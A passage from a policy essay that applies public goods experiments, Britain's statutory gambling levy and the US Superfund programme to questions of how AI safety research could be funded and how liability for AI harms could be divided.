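$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4).$$

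A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. The table shows what one player earns in the extreme cases.

| | Other three give everything | Other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Player keeps 20 | 44 | 20 |

Keeping the tokens is better by 12 in both columns. If all four players therefore keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 when they could have had 32.

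Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return. The dilemma exists whenever this return is below 1, so that giving costs the giver money, but the return multiplied by the number of players is above 1, so that giving benefits the group. The open testing method in the first section had the same return, since each developer stood to gain $40 million from a $100 million project.

### How much people give

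Theory predicts that everybody gives nothing. Marwell and Ames tested this in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981) on high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, by post and telephone. Each student believed they belonged to a group of 80 and had 225 tokens to divide. A kept token paid one cent. A token put in the group's account paid about 2.2 cents, split 80 ways, so the giver got back roughly 0.03 cents. Marwell and Ames also described the set-up to a panel of experts, nearly all economists. Five of the six who made predictions said theory implied gifts of zero or close to it. Their own guesses about what people would do averaged around 20 per cent of the tokens.

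The students gave 42 per cent. Marwell and Ames then changed one feature after another to see what would bring the figure down.

| Version of the game | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Basic game | 42% |
| Project worth almost nothing below a threshold | 51% |
| Players who had taken part before | 47% |
| Stakes five times higher | 28–35% |
| Group must spend its earnings together | 84% |
| First-year graduate students in economics | 20% |

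Higher stakes reduced giving but did not come close to eliminating it. The economics students were the exception. More than a third of them refused to say what a fair contribution would be, or gave an answer too complicated to classify. Three-quarters of the other players thought a fair person would give about half or more. It's unclear whether economics attracts people who think this way or teaches them to.

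Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, examined why large groups are supposed to contribute less, separately varying the number of players and the return each player received from a contributed token. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, report the average contributions from that experiment. With a return of 0.3, groups of four contributed 13 per cent of their tokens and groups of ten contributed 29 per cent. With a return of 0.75, they contributed 50 and 46 per cent. So the return made a large difference, and adding players did no harm by itself. That makes some sense, because at a fixed return of 0.3 a token produces 1.2 tokens for a group of four and 3 for a group of ten. Larger groups did free-ride more when the extra members reduced each person's return, as they would if the group had to share a fixed benefit.

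In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 and found that the biggest groups gave at least as much as the small ones when the return was low. Most of these players earned course credit rather than cash. Nosenzo and colleagues tested groups as small as two. At a return of 0.75, all their groups began by giving about three-quarters of their tokens, but giving fell faster in the larger groups, and pairs did best overall. Small groups seem to help most when each player already has a good reason to give.

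### Why giving decays

Most of Marwell and Ames's players decided only once, so they had no chance to give and then see others keep their money. Giving falls sharply when the game is repeated. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) summarises a survey of 12 experiments in which players gave between 40 and 60 per cent of their tokens in the first rounds. In the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

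Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a likely reason. They had 44 students in Zurich play the standard game once, but first asked each student to fill in a table showing how much they would give if the other three players gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. A die roll then picked one player in each group whose table would count for real, so a careless answer could cost that player money.

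Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30 per cent, wrote zero in every row. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, then gave less as it rose further. Three fitted none of these groups. Only four students matched the others' average exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than it.

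This mixture is enough to wreck cooperation even though free riders are a minority. Suppose that three players always match what the other players gave on average in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The three each give 10 tokens in round one. Each of them sees the others giving 10, 10 and 0, an average of 6.7, and gives that amount in round two. In round three they give 4.4, and by round five about 2. Real conditional cooperators also prefer to give a little less than the others, so the decline can start without a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline mainly to this preference.

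A voluntary scheme among companies could break down in the same way. A company willing to pay its share as long as its competitors pay theirs has no reason to continue once it sees one of them stop.

### What punishment does

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what everyone had given and could assign punishment points to each other. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. Assigning points cost the punisher money too, from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. If players cared only about money, none would punish in the last round, everyone would know this, and the extra stage would have no effect.

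Players gave much more when they could punish one another. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, they gave an average of 18.2 tokens out of 20 in the last round, compared with 3.2 when they could not punish. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, the figures were 12.3 and 1.9. The further someone fell below the others' average, the more punishment points they received, and most of those punished gave more in the next round. Players punished even in the final round, and even when they knew they would never meet the same person again. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. In a separate questionnaire, students imagined meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when everybody else had given about 16, and their median annoyance rating was 6 out of 7.

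The threat of punishment mattered at least as much as actual punishment. The same students played the game with and without punishment, and their giving jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it was no longer allowed.

In round one, players with the power to punish earned about 40 per cent less than players without it, because they spent so much on punishing each other. The stable groups with this power were ahead from round four, and the reshuffled groups only from round nine. By the end, they earned about 20 and 10 per cent more, respectively. Someone therefore has to pay to make the threat of punishment believable before the benefit arrives. In the laboratory, angry cooperators did so. Companies don't usually spend their own money to punish a competitor that contributes too little to a joint research fund, and a legal duty to pay makes enforcement the state's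 job.

### Kindness or confusion?

A sceptic can explain much of this by confusion rather than generosity. The selfish choice is zero, the lowest possible contribution, so any mistake looks like a gift. Players who pick a number at random because they don't understand the game will give 10 tokens on average, then less as they work out the rules. This would account for both the high initial contributions and their decline.

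There is some evidence for this. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave players different returns at random and changed them after every decision. They saw much more free-riding than earlier experimenters had, and contributions declined very little over the rounds.

Those who think players give out of kindness rather than confusion have several replies. All 44 of the Zurich students who filled in contribution tables had first answered ten questions about the payoffs correctly. Marwell and Ames's experienced players gave 47 per cent the second time they played, slightly more than the beginners. And confusion doesn't easily explain why people who had learned over ten rounds to give almost nothing gave generously in round eleven, once the others could punish them.

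These replies don't fully answer the objection. A student can calculate payoffs correctly in a quiz without noticing that giving nothing always earns the most. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West reported in 2016 that people also behaved like conditional cooperators when playing with computers, which couldn't benefit from their gifts. Confusion and conditional cooperation probably both play a part. The distinction matters little for who should pay, because under either explanation giving falls when nobody enforces it. If anything, confusion makes the outlook for voluntary funding worse, because a company with a finance department is less likely than a student to contribute by mistake.

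### Do compulsory payments displace voluntary ones?

If a government makes people pay for a project, they may give less voluntarily. Suppose three players have 7 tokens each, and each would have given 3 to the project. If the government takes 2 from each player and puts them into the project, players who care only about the project's total will each give 1, leaving the total unchanged.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested this prediction in the laboratory and found that compulsory payments displaced only some of the voluntary ones. Taxed players contributed significantly more in total, which he took as a sign that people get some satisfaction from giving itself. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, later repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete displacement.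 A third experiment, *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, ruled out complete displacement in the comparison closest to Andreoni's design, but not in the other two.

Displacement is therefore likely to be large, but it can't exceed what companies were already giving, so a levy that raises more than that must increase the total. With AI, donations to outside research are so small that there is little to displace. Internal safety budgets are a bigger worry, because a developer that has to pay $50 million a year into a public research fund might take some of it from its own safety team's budget.

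### Olson's small group and the frontier developers

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups can escape the dilemma if one member is large enough. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $100 million and would save the largest developer $120 million, the second $30 million and the third $20 million. The largest developer has reason to pay for all of it, since it would still gain $20 million. The other two then have no reason to contribute. They gain $30 million and $20 million, so the second developer gains more than the one that paid.

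In an experiment close to this situation, Marwell and Ames told players that their group had only four members, some of whom had such a large share in the project that they could profit from their own investment whatever the others did. These players put in 87 per cent of their tokens, and the rest still put in about 60 per cent. The big players paid, as Olson expected, but the small ones exploited them much less than they could have.

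If Olson's argument holds, the handful of frontier developers will do some shared safety research without outside pressure. A developer with a lot of revenue at stake has good reason to fund methods that prevent embarrassing failures, even if its competitors copy them. The same argument implies that developers are much less likely to fund research whose benefits go mainly to the public, such as the testing method in the first section, which no developer would have paid for alone.

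Two features of the AI industry make free-riding a bigger problem than in Olson's case. Several of the developers are of comparable size, so none of them is the obvious one to pay, and each can wait for another to go first. The developers are also rivals. In the laboratory game, a player loses nothing when somebody else earns more, but a developer that publishes a fix for a competitor's most dangerous flaw may lose customers to that competitor, so its true gain from the research could be well below $120 million.

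On the other hand, when there are only a few companies, they can watch each other and negotiate. In the market experiments that Nosenzo and colleagues review, pairs of sellers were better than larger groups at keeping prices high. The same ability to cooperate might help developers sustain a research fund, although competition authorities have reason to be suspicious of rivals that cooperate well.

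It is uncertain how far these results apply to companies. *Children's Altruism* points out that the overwhelming majority of these experiments used college undergraduates, and Fehr and Gächter's players earned an average of about $34. Unlike a student giving away 8 tokens, a chief executive answers to shareholders and works with people who, rather like the economics students, have spent years learning to look for the profitable choice. The players were also anonymous, had equal amounts of money and knew precisely what a gift would produce. Companies have reputations to protect, which should make them give more, but nobody can tell them what $1 million of safety research will achieve, which should make them give less. The experiments show that unenforced giving tends to decline and that credible threats can stop the decline, but they don't show what percentage of revenue a company will give.

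### When gambling companies chose their own donations

Under the old rules, a British gambling company had to contribute to research, education and treatment as a condition of its licence. But the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, never fixed the sum, so "the amounts contributed were voluntary". When the government began consulting on a levy in October 2023, it said that some operators were giving as little as £1 a year.

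Others gave much more. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that passed it on to treatment services and researchers. For many years GambleAware asked companies for 0.1 per cent of their gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win back. In 2019, when politicians were already calling for a compulsory levy, five of the largest operators promised to raise their contributions to 1 per cent by 2023. By the last years of the voluntary system, GambleAware was receiving roughly £50 million a year.

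This looks much like Olson's prediction, with a few large companies giving most of the money while small ones sent in a pound. It also looks like Fehr and Gächter's, since the large increase came when the threat of compulsion was getting serious. The two explanations are hard to separate because the largest companies also had the most to lose from a new law. The system did raise substantial money, but the total depended on the goodwill of a few companies, which could cut their contributions whenever they liked.

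*Fair Game*, a 2014 report by Rebecca Cassidy and colleagues at Goldsmiths, University of London, argued that gambling research depended heavily on industry support and that this shaped the questions researchers studied. The idea of the "problem gambler" suited the industry because it directed attention to what was wrong with certain customers and away from the products and the companies that sold them. Industry support can have this effect without anyone falsifying a result. A researcher studying why some people become addicted may get a grant, while one studying whether a particular slot machine is too addictive to sell may need data that only the manufacturer has.

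The same problem could easily arise in AI. A fund that depends on developers' donations might pay for excellent work on how users misuse chatbots but very little on whether companies should have released them.

### The levy

The levy took effect on 6 April 2025 and applies to every company licensed to operate gambling in Great Britain. The final regulations set the rate at 1.1 per cent of gross gambling yield for online operators, 0.5 per cent for betting shops and land-based casinos, and as low as 0.1 per cent for some other businesses, such as lotteries. An online casino that takes £1 billion in stakes and pays back £950 million has a yield of £50 million and owes £550,000. InterGame's *Dates set for UK statutory levy online slot stake limits* gives the first two rates as 1 and 0.4 per cent, which were the government's original proposals.

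According to NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*, the levy is worth about £100 million a year. That is around twice what GambleAware was receiving, so the total would have increased even if the levy had replaced all voluntary giving. The amounts in the table are based on an assumed income of £100 million.

| Purpose | Share | Amount a year | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
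| Treatment | 50% | £50m | NHS England and equivalent bodies in Scotland and Wales |
| Prevention | 30% | £30m | Office for Health Improvement and Disparities in England; Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | 20% | £20m | UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission |

The government had considered giving 40 to 60 per cent of the levy to treatment, 15 to 30 per cent to prevention and 10 to 20 per cent to research, according to GamCare's *The Statutory Levy*. Prevention and research both ended up at the top of their ranges. Gambling research in Britain therefore gets about £20 million a year from the industry, which is more than the AI Safety Fund has received in total.

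The levy closely follows the polluter-pays principle in its broad sense, because companies pay for treating the damage as well as for preventing it. But it barely rewards a company for doing less damage. Two online casinos with the same yield pay the same amount, even if one shuts out addicted customers and the other sends them free bets. The first casino saves only about a penny of levy for every pound of revenue it gives up. The different rates reflect risk only roughly. IBTimes UK's *NHS to Benefit from £100 Million Gambling Levy for Addiction Treatment* cites a health survey in which problem gambling was eight times as common among people who play online slots and casino games as in the general population. Online operators pay only a little over twice the rate of a betting shop. A charge on AI developers' revenue or computing power would also barely reward a developer for doing less damage.

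It is also unclear who ultimately pays the levy, because an operator can recover 1.1 per cent of its yield by offering slightly worse odds or smaller bonuses. Gamblers would then pay in proportion to their losses, and people with an addiction would pay the most towards their own treatment.

A yearly charge on current licence holders deals quite well with companies that go bankrupt. Nobody has to trace which operator harmed which patient, and the surviving companies cover the cost of harm caused by a failed one. But illegal gambling websites don't pay the charge, and when their customers need help from the NHS, the licensed companies and other taxpayers cover the cost.

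### Taking control away from the industry

The change in who decides how the money is spent may matter more than the extra money, and ministers repeatedly insisted on it. In a February 2025 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website of parliamentary records, a minister said that statutory bodies should make the key decisions about research, prevention and treatment. The minister also described the levy as £100 million of "public money", although it comes entirely from private companies. Once a company has paid a levy, it has no more say over how the money is spent than someone who has paid income tax. In its guide *Statutory gambling levy*, the government promises prevention work in England that is "fully independent of the influence of the gambling industry".

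Researchers no longer have to please a gambling company to win a grant, but the total available still depends on how well gambling companies are doing, because the levy is a percentage of what gamblers lose. If prevention works well and online losses fall by a tenth, online operators' payments for prevention, treatment and research also fall by a tenth. With addiction, the need for treatment may lag behind losses by several years, so the money could fall before the need does.

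### A slow and awkward handover

The UK government set up the new system for collecting money faster than the one for spending it. It named the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities to lead prevention in England only in February 2025, two months before the levy began. Companies had until 1 October to make their first payments, according to *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Treatment charities still had patients to see in the meantime. In its response to the levy consultation, the government told operators that they must keep contributing through the existing voluntary system during the transition.

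The arrangements for research took even longer. In a December 2025 statement, also on Parallel Parliament, a minister said that a national centre to coordinate gambling research would formally launch in April 2026, a year after the levy began. Researchers could apply for some of the money before then, but a young scientist deciding whether to enter the field would have had to do so while much was still uncertain.

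Prevention money was still reaching new recipients well into 2026. *Glasgow awarded levy grant to tackle gambling-related harms* (Evans, 2026) reported that the city, where gambling harm costs more than £15 million, won more than £3.44 million over three years. The government added seven organisations to England's prevention fund on 6 November, bringing the total to 40, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). One of the seven was Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling websites.

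The older charities had a harder time. GambleAware announced in July 2025 that it would close because the new public bodies were taking over its work. GamCare, the charity that runs the national gambling helpline, had to move from industry donations to levy grants. Its reserves rose to £16 million during the change, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026). It is sensible for a charity to build reserves when it doesn't know what grants it will get next year, but £16 million is also a lot of gambling support money to leave unspent. In August 2026, sixteen months after the levy began, a *New Statesman* article still called the national support network "delicate" (Storer, 2026, *The fragility of gambling recovery care*).

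The practical trouble reflects a disagreement about what role to give people whom the industry used to pay. The organisations with the most experience of treating gamblers gained it largely with industry funding. Excluding them would protect the new system's independence but lose much of its expertise, while keeping them would leave some critics unconvinced that anything had changed. The government said it wanted to protect the existing services' "valuable experience". Choosing would be harder under a future levy on AI developers, because so many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

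## Superfund: making polluters clean up toxic sites

Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, usually called Superfund, the US government looks for the companies connected with each abandoned toxic waste site and makes them clean it up or pay for the work. This is nearly the opposite of Britain's gambling levy, under which nobody has to show which company harmed which customer. Superfund also has a trust fund for sites whose polluters have disappeared or gone broke. Taxes on industry provided most of the fund's money at first, general taxpayers took over for about 25 years, and industry now pays most of it again.

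### From discovery to bill

The process starts when somebody reports a contaminated site to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Officials inspect the site and score the threat it poses. If the score is high enough, EPA can propose the site for its National Priorities List, invite public comments and then decide whether to add it. The list had 1,340 active sites in March 2025, according to *Superfund* (Gómez, 2025), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. About a tenth are federal facilities such as military bases, and the agencies that run them have to pay for the cleanup from their own budgets.

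EPA then identifies the responsible parties. These can be the site's current owners and operators, those who ran it in the past, the companies that produced the waste, and any haulier that chose to take it there. EPA usually tries to negotiate a settlement in which these parties agree to clean up the site. It can also order them to do it, or hire its own contractors and sue them for the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) describes the incentives to settle. A party that settles gains protection from claims by the other responsible parties, and often a promise that the government won't sue it again. One that defies an order risks fines of up to $25,000 a day under the statute, plus punitive damages of up to three times what the government spends on the cleanup.

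Whoever leads the cleanup, engineers study the contamination and compare possible remedies, EPA chooses one, and contractors design and build it. This can take many years, and sites where waste stays in the ground need checking long afterwards. In an emergency, EPA can act immediately and leave disputes over payment until later.

### Who is liable, and for how much

Courts have interpreted liability under the law as strict, retroactive, and joint and several.

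- *Strict* liability means that a party has to pay even if it was careful. Having obeyed every rule of the time, or held a government permit, is no defence.
- *Retroactive* liability means that the law covers waste that people dumped before Congress passed it in December 1980.
- *Joint and several* liability means that the government can make any one party pay the whole bill, however small its part in the contamination. That party can then sue the others for a contribution. It escapes joint liability if it can prove that its own waste couldn't have added to the problem.

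Suppose a site costs $100 million to clean up. Company A sent 40 per cent of the waste, and B and C sent 30 per cent each, but C is bankrupt. C's $30 million is the orphan share.

| | Share of waste | A and B cover the orphan share | Trust fund covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | $57m | $40m |
| Company B | 30% | $43m | $30m |
| Company C (bankrupt) | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Trust fund | none | $0 | $30m |

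In the third column, A and B split C's share in the ratio 40 to 30, so A pays $100 million × 40/70. EPA could also collect the entire $100 million from B and leave B to recover $57 million from A. If A then went bankrupt too, B would pay the full $100 million despite being responsible for only 30 per cent of the waste. The example assumes that a court divides costs by volume. Under the law, courts use "equitable factors", so the parties could dispute, for instance, whether a barrel of solvent should count for more than a barrel of sludge.

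Real settlements often fall between the two columns. Under EPA's *Guidance* (1996) on orphan shares, the agency considers the share of insolvent or defunct parties when deciding how much to concede to the solvent ones. If EPA absorbed half of C's share, A would pay about $49 million and B about $36 million.

Joint liability lets the government pursue a few large companies and leave them to find the other polluters. The public also doesn't have to pay just because one polluter went bankrupt. The disadvantage is that a company's bill depends on the finances of unrelated polluters that used the same dump.

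### Who has paid

GAO's *Superfund* (1999) reported that responsible parties were carrying out about 70 per cent of long-term cleanups. This was partly because EPA had adopted a policy in 1989 of pursuing polluters before spending its own money. Responsible parties did less of the preliminary and emergency work. In the early 1990s they conducted about half of the site studies and between a quarter and a third of the quicker, cheaper cleanups, according to Acton's Congressional Budget Office testimony, *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (1995).

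EPA was much worse at recovering money it had already spent. By late 1998 it had spent $15.9 billion on the programme and reached agreements to recover $2.4 billion, or about 15 per cent. Some of the rest was never recoverable because no solvent polluter existed. But GAO found that EPA had lost the chance to collect almost $2 billion because it left much of its indirect costs, the expense of running the programme, out of the bills. By then EPA had devised a better method, which its managers thought could bring in another $629 million from open cases, but it was not yet using it.

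The amounts have grown considerably since then. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports that responsible and other parties have committed $52.5 billion since 1980, with $44.2 billion for cleanup and $8.3 billion to reimburse the agency. In the year to September 2025, EPA secured $714 million for cleanup and future work and recovered $174 million of its past costs. The totals since 1980 are promises rather than payments, and some come from parties that are not private companies.

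Governments can be polluters too, and then taxpayers pay under the polluter-pays principle. The parties to a $151 million settlement over lead contamination at Raritan Bay in New Jersey included a township, the state and several federal agencies, alongside NL Industries, whose smelter slag and battery casings had gone into a seawall. EPA nonetheless described the deal as making responsible parties pay rather than taxpayers. In a $62 million settlement in Florida, the state committed more than $30 million.

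EPA holds some of the settlement money in separate accounts, each reserved for a particular site. By September 2025 it had collected more than $8.8 billion in these accounts, according to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). More than half of the listed sites have no account, and money left over from one site isn't automatically available for another.

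### The taxes that lapsed and came back

Congress originally financed most of the trust fund with special taxes. Before the taxes expired, oil companies paid 9.7 cents a barrel and chemical companies paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton, depending on the substance. From 1986, larger companies of all kinds also paid 0.12 per cent of their taxable income above $2 million, under a special definition of income. The taxes spread the orphan share across industries that had probably caused much of the contamination, whether or not a particular taxpayer had caused any.

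Congress let all of the Superfund taxes expire at the end of 1995. Most of the fund's new money then came from general taxation, and its remaining balance was nearly gone by 2005. The liability rules had not changed, but when no liable polluter could be made to pay, the public now paid for the cleanup instead of the industry. Gómez puts annual appropriations at about $2.6 billion in fiscal 1999 (apparently in recent prices) and shows that they generally declined afterward. EPA officials blamed the shrinking budget for part of the slowdown in finishing sites, though the remaining sites were also harder and more expensive to clean up.

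The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 brought back the chemical taxes from July 2022 at double the old rates. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 restored the oil tax from January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation. Congress did not revive the tax on corporate income. The taxes have raised large sums, but much less than officials expected.

| Fiscal year of collection | Raised by the revived taxes |
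|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.44bn |
| 2024 | $1.46bn |
| 2025 | $1.61bn |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1.71bn |

EPA had predicted $2.5 billion in its 2024 budget request. Still, industry taxes now finance most of the programme, as the Office of Management and Budget acknowledges. For fiscal 2026, EPA had $1.61 billion from the taxes and only $283 million from its ordinary Superfund appropriation. It now uses the tax revenue to fund its long-term cleanup and enforcement programmes.

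The oil tax is hard to defend as a charge on polluters. It raised $905 million of the $1.46 billion collected in 2024, yet Superfund generally doesn't cover petroleum contamination, and a separate fund pays for oil spills. Supporters of the taxes say they insure the public against polluters that go bankrupt. Opponents reply that many of the companies taxed never contaminated anything, and that most of those that did already pay through the liability system. Both descriptions are accurate. A per-barrel tax also has the same weakness as the gambling levy, because careful and careless refineries pay the same rate.

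The industry probably passes at least some of the tax on to its customers. A barrel holds 42 US gallons, so the tax of 16.4 cents a barrel is about 0.4 cents a gallon. In February 2026, Republicans in both chambers of Congress reintroduced the Pay Less at the Pump Act, which would repeal the oil tax (Borst, 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*). If the tax were repealed, someone else would have to cover the orphan shares it now pays for, or cleanup would slow down.

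### Bankruptcy and restructuring

A polluter can legally avoid its cleanup bill through bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law is meant to give a debtor a fresh start and divide what is left fairly among its creditors, whereas Superfund is meant to make the polluter pay. By the time a company files, it may have almost nothing left. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2005) counted more than 231,000 business bankruptcies in fiscal years 1998 to 2003, and the Justice Department pursued environmental claims in 136 of them. Nobody knows how many of the others had cleanup obligations, because no agency collected that information.

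A company can also keep its valuable assets in one subsidiary and its contaminated land in another. If the second subsidiary has $5 million and faces a $30 million cleanup, it can fail and leave $25 million unpaid while the rest of the group stays in business. Moving assets to escape a debt may be illegal, but GAO found that such cases are hard for EPA to detect and for prosecutors to win. Long cleanups also give companies plenty of time to restructure.

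Congress had foreseen part of this problem. The 1980 law told EPA to require businesses that handle hazardous substances to prove they could pay for a future cleanup, for example with a bank letter of credit or money in trust. Nearly 25 years later, EPA had not carried this out, citing other priorities and a lack of funds. Mines and metal-plating works could therefore operate without setting any money aside. EPA did ask for such guarantees when it settled with polluters, but it did little to check that the polluters had provided them.

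Some companies survive but can't afford their share. EPA can accept a smaller payment if the full amount would stop a business from carrying out its basic operations. This is sensible because bankrupting the company might recover even less, but it increases what others have to pay. The total size of the orphan share is unclear. GAO's *Superfund* (2009) recommended that EPA tell Congress how many sites lacked a solvent responsible party and what this cost, but EPA declined.

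### The cost of dividing the blame

Critics complained from early on that Superfund produced more lawsuits than cleanups. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested this by separating cleanup spending from transaction costs, meaning money spent on deciding who should pay. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) examined insurers and very large industrial firms. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993), which EPA partly funded, surveyed 108 smaller firms.

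| Whose spending | Period | Share that was transaction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Four insurers | 1986–89 | 88% |
| Five firms with revenues above $20bn | 1984–89 | 19% |
| 108 smaller firms at 18 sites | 1981–91 | 21% |
| All private parties at those 18 sites (estimate) | 1981–91 | 32% |

Among the 108 firms, 65 per cent of transaction costs went on legal work, or about 14 per cent of everything the firms spent. Most of the rest paid for other staff and consultants who negotiated over liability.

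The 32 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 20 to 44 per cent. Acton (who had also led the first RAND study) thought it was too high, because half of the 18 sites had more than 50 responsible parties, whereas a representative sample would have included only two or three such sites. Companies also do much of their arguing before the expensive cleanup work starts. Transaction costs made up 51 per cent of spending before the first full site study but only 20 per cent once cleanup had begun. Acton expected the final share at these sites to be in the low twenties.

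Small firms fared much worse. Those with annual revenues below $100 million spent an average of 60 per cent on transaction costs, mainly, it seems, because they had usually sent little waste. A company responsible for 1 per cent of a site still needs a lawyer, and legal fees don't shrink in proportion to its share.

This explains some of the alarming figures in the political debate. A paint industry association said its members had spent 71 per cent of their Superfund money on transaction costs, but it had averaged the companies' percentages without weighting them by size. A firm that spent $900 of its $1,000 on lawyers counted as much as one that spent $1 million of its $10 million. GAO surveyed America's largest corporations in 1994 and found that legal expenses made up about a third of Superfund spending at the median company. When Acton weighted the answers by the amounts spent, the share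 fell to between 23 and 28 per cent.

Acton's best estimate was that transaction costs made up 27 per cent of all Superfund spending, private and federal. At that rate, a $100 million cleanup comes with another $37 million in transaction costs. The evidence suggested that private companies could do the same work for 13 per cent less than the government, so a $100 million government cleanup would cost them $87 million. Transaction costs at 27 per cent of total spending would bring that to about $119 million. On this rough calculation, the liability system costs more overall than paying for the cleanup from public funds, though collecting taxes costs something too. Its defenders have to argue that it is worth the extra money because the right people pay, or because it prevents contamination.

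These figures are also three decades old. GAO later found that the number of Superfund cases filed each year in federal district courts fell by almost half between 1994 and 2007. Fewer new sites were being added to the list, EPA was encouraging settlements, and courts had already resolved many of the legal questions. Much of the cost in the 1980s and early 1990s may have come from working out what a new law meant.

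### Did liability make companies more careful?

Superfund should have given companies, at least those that expected to remain solvent, a reason to produce less waste, recycle more and choose their dumps carefully, because they would have to clean up their own waste. Dixon and colleagues listed this incentive among the law's possible benefits but did not measure it.

The timing of the contamination fits the theory. In a 1993 EPA survey, officials reported that 72 per cent of non-federal sites had received no waste since 1986. Acton expected new Superfund sites to be fairly rare, partly because of the "increased vigilance" prompted by the law. Additions to the list also fell, from over 400 in 1983 to about 20 a year between 1998 and 2007.

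None of this shows that liability was the cause. Another federal law was tightening the rules for handling hazardous waste during the same period, and Acton credited it as well. The first lists contained a backlog from many decades, so additions were bound to fall. States also took over more sites. A convincing test would compare similar companies that did and did not face liability, which these national totals don't allow. It is reasonable to believe that Superfund made large companies more careful, but the evidence is circumstantial.

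The effect should be weaker for a company with little to lose. Suppose a firm worth $10 million has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so it would be worth spending $500,000 to remove the risk. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 million it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. It will save the $500,000 and take the chance. EPA's long failure to make firms prove in advance that they could pay mattered because such a requirement would change this calculation.

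### Charging for the past

The main objection to retroactive liability is that a company that dumped waste legally in 1965 can't go back and choose differently. Making companies more careful doesn't justify it, because liability for future conduct alone would have the same effect. The people who profited may also be long gone. Shareholders have sold their shares, employees have retired, and customers enjoyed lower prices for decades without knowing why. Insurers also objected that they had set their premiums in the 1960s and 1970s without anticipating such claims.

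The usual defence is that somebody has to pay for the cleanup, and a company that helped cause the problem should pay before a taxpayer who had nothing to do with it. Some of the dumping was also illegal. In the 1993 survey, EPA's site managers said the activities that caused the contamination were definitely or probably illegal at 35 per cent of non-federal sites.

Acton estimated that about 70 per cent of all Superfund liability could come from before 1981. Excusing legal dumping before that date could have cost the government up to $1.3 billion a year, nearly as much as the programme's entire 1995 budget of $1.4 billion. It would also have created a new unfairness unless the government refunded up to $9.9 billion, because companies that had cooperated would have paid while those that had stalled escaped. Businesses might then have delayed complying with the next unpopular law.

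The defence is stronger for a company's own share than for the orphan share. In the example, there is a fair case for charging company B its $30 million. Charging B another $13 million because C went bankrupt 20 years later is harder to justify, since B may never have dealt with C. Having the fund pay for C removes the harshest part of the system while B still pays its own share. Congress has softened other parts by exempting many lenders, recyclers and innocent buyers, and anyone who sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material to a listed site before April 2001.

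### When the author of an AI harm is broke or unknown

AI harms could easily produce orphan shares. Suppose a start-up with $10 million builds an agent on a large developer's model, and the agent causes $200 million of damage to other businesses. A court decides that the start-up was 80 per cent responsible and the developer 20 per cent. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays $40 million, the start-up pays the $10 million it has, and the victims bear the other $150 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $190 million and the victims recover everything.

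Joint liability would give the developer a strong reason to check what its customers were building and whether they could pay for their mistakes. But it would charge the developer almost five times its share, and might make it refuse to serve small companies or stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify. An AI law could avoid Superfund's worst fairness problem, liability for conduct that predates the law, by announcing the rule before the harm occurs, although the same question would arise for models already in circulation.

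Blame may be harder to divide for AI harms than it was for toxic waste. Barrels stay where they were left, and even poor delivery records give a rough idea of who sent what. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, investigators may not be able to establish which model it ran on, let alone who gave it instructions. Joint liability doesn't help if they can't identify any responsible party, so only a fund, insurance or the government can pay. Some proposals would pool liability among AI companies for this reason.

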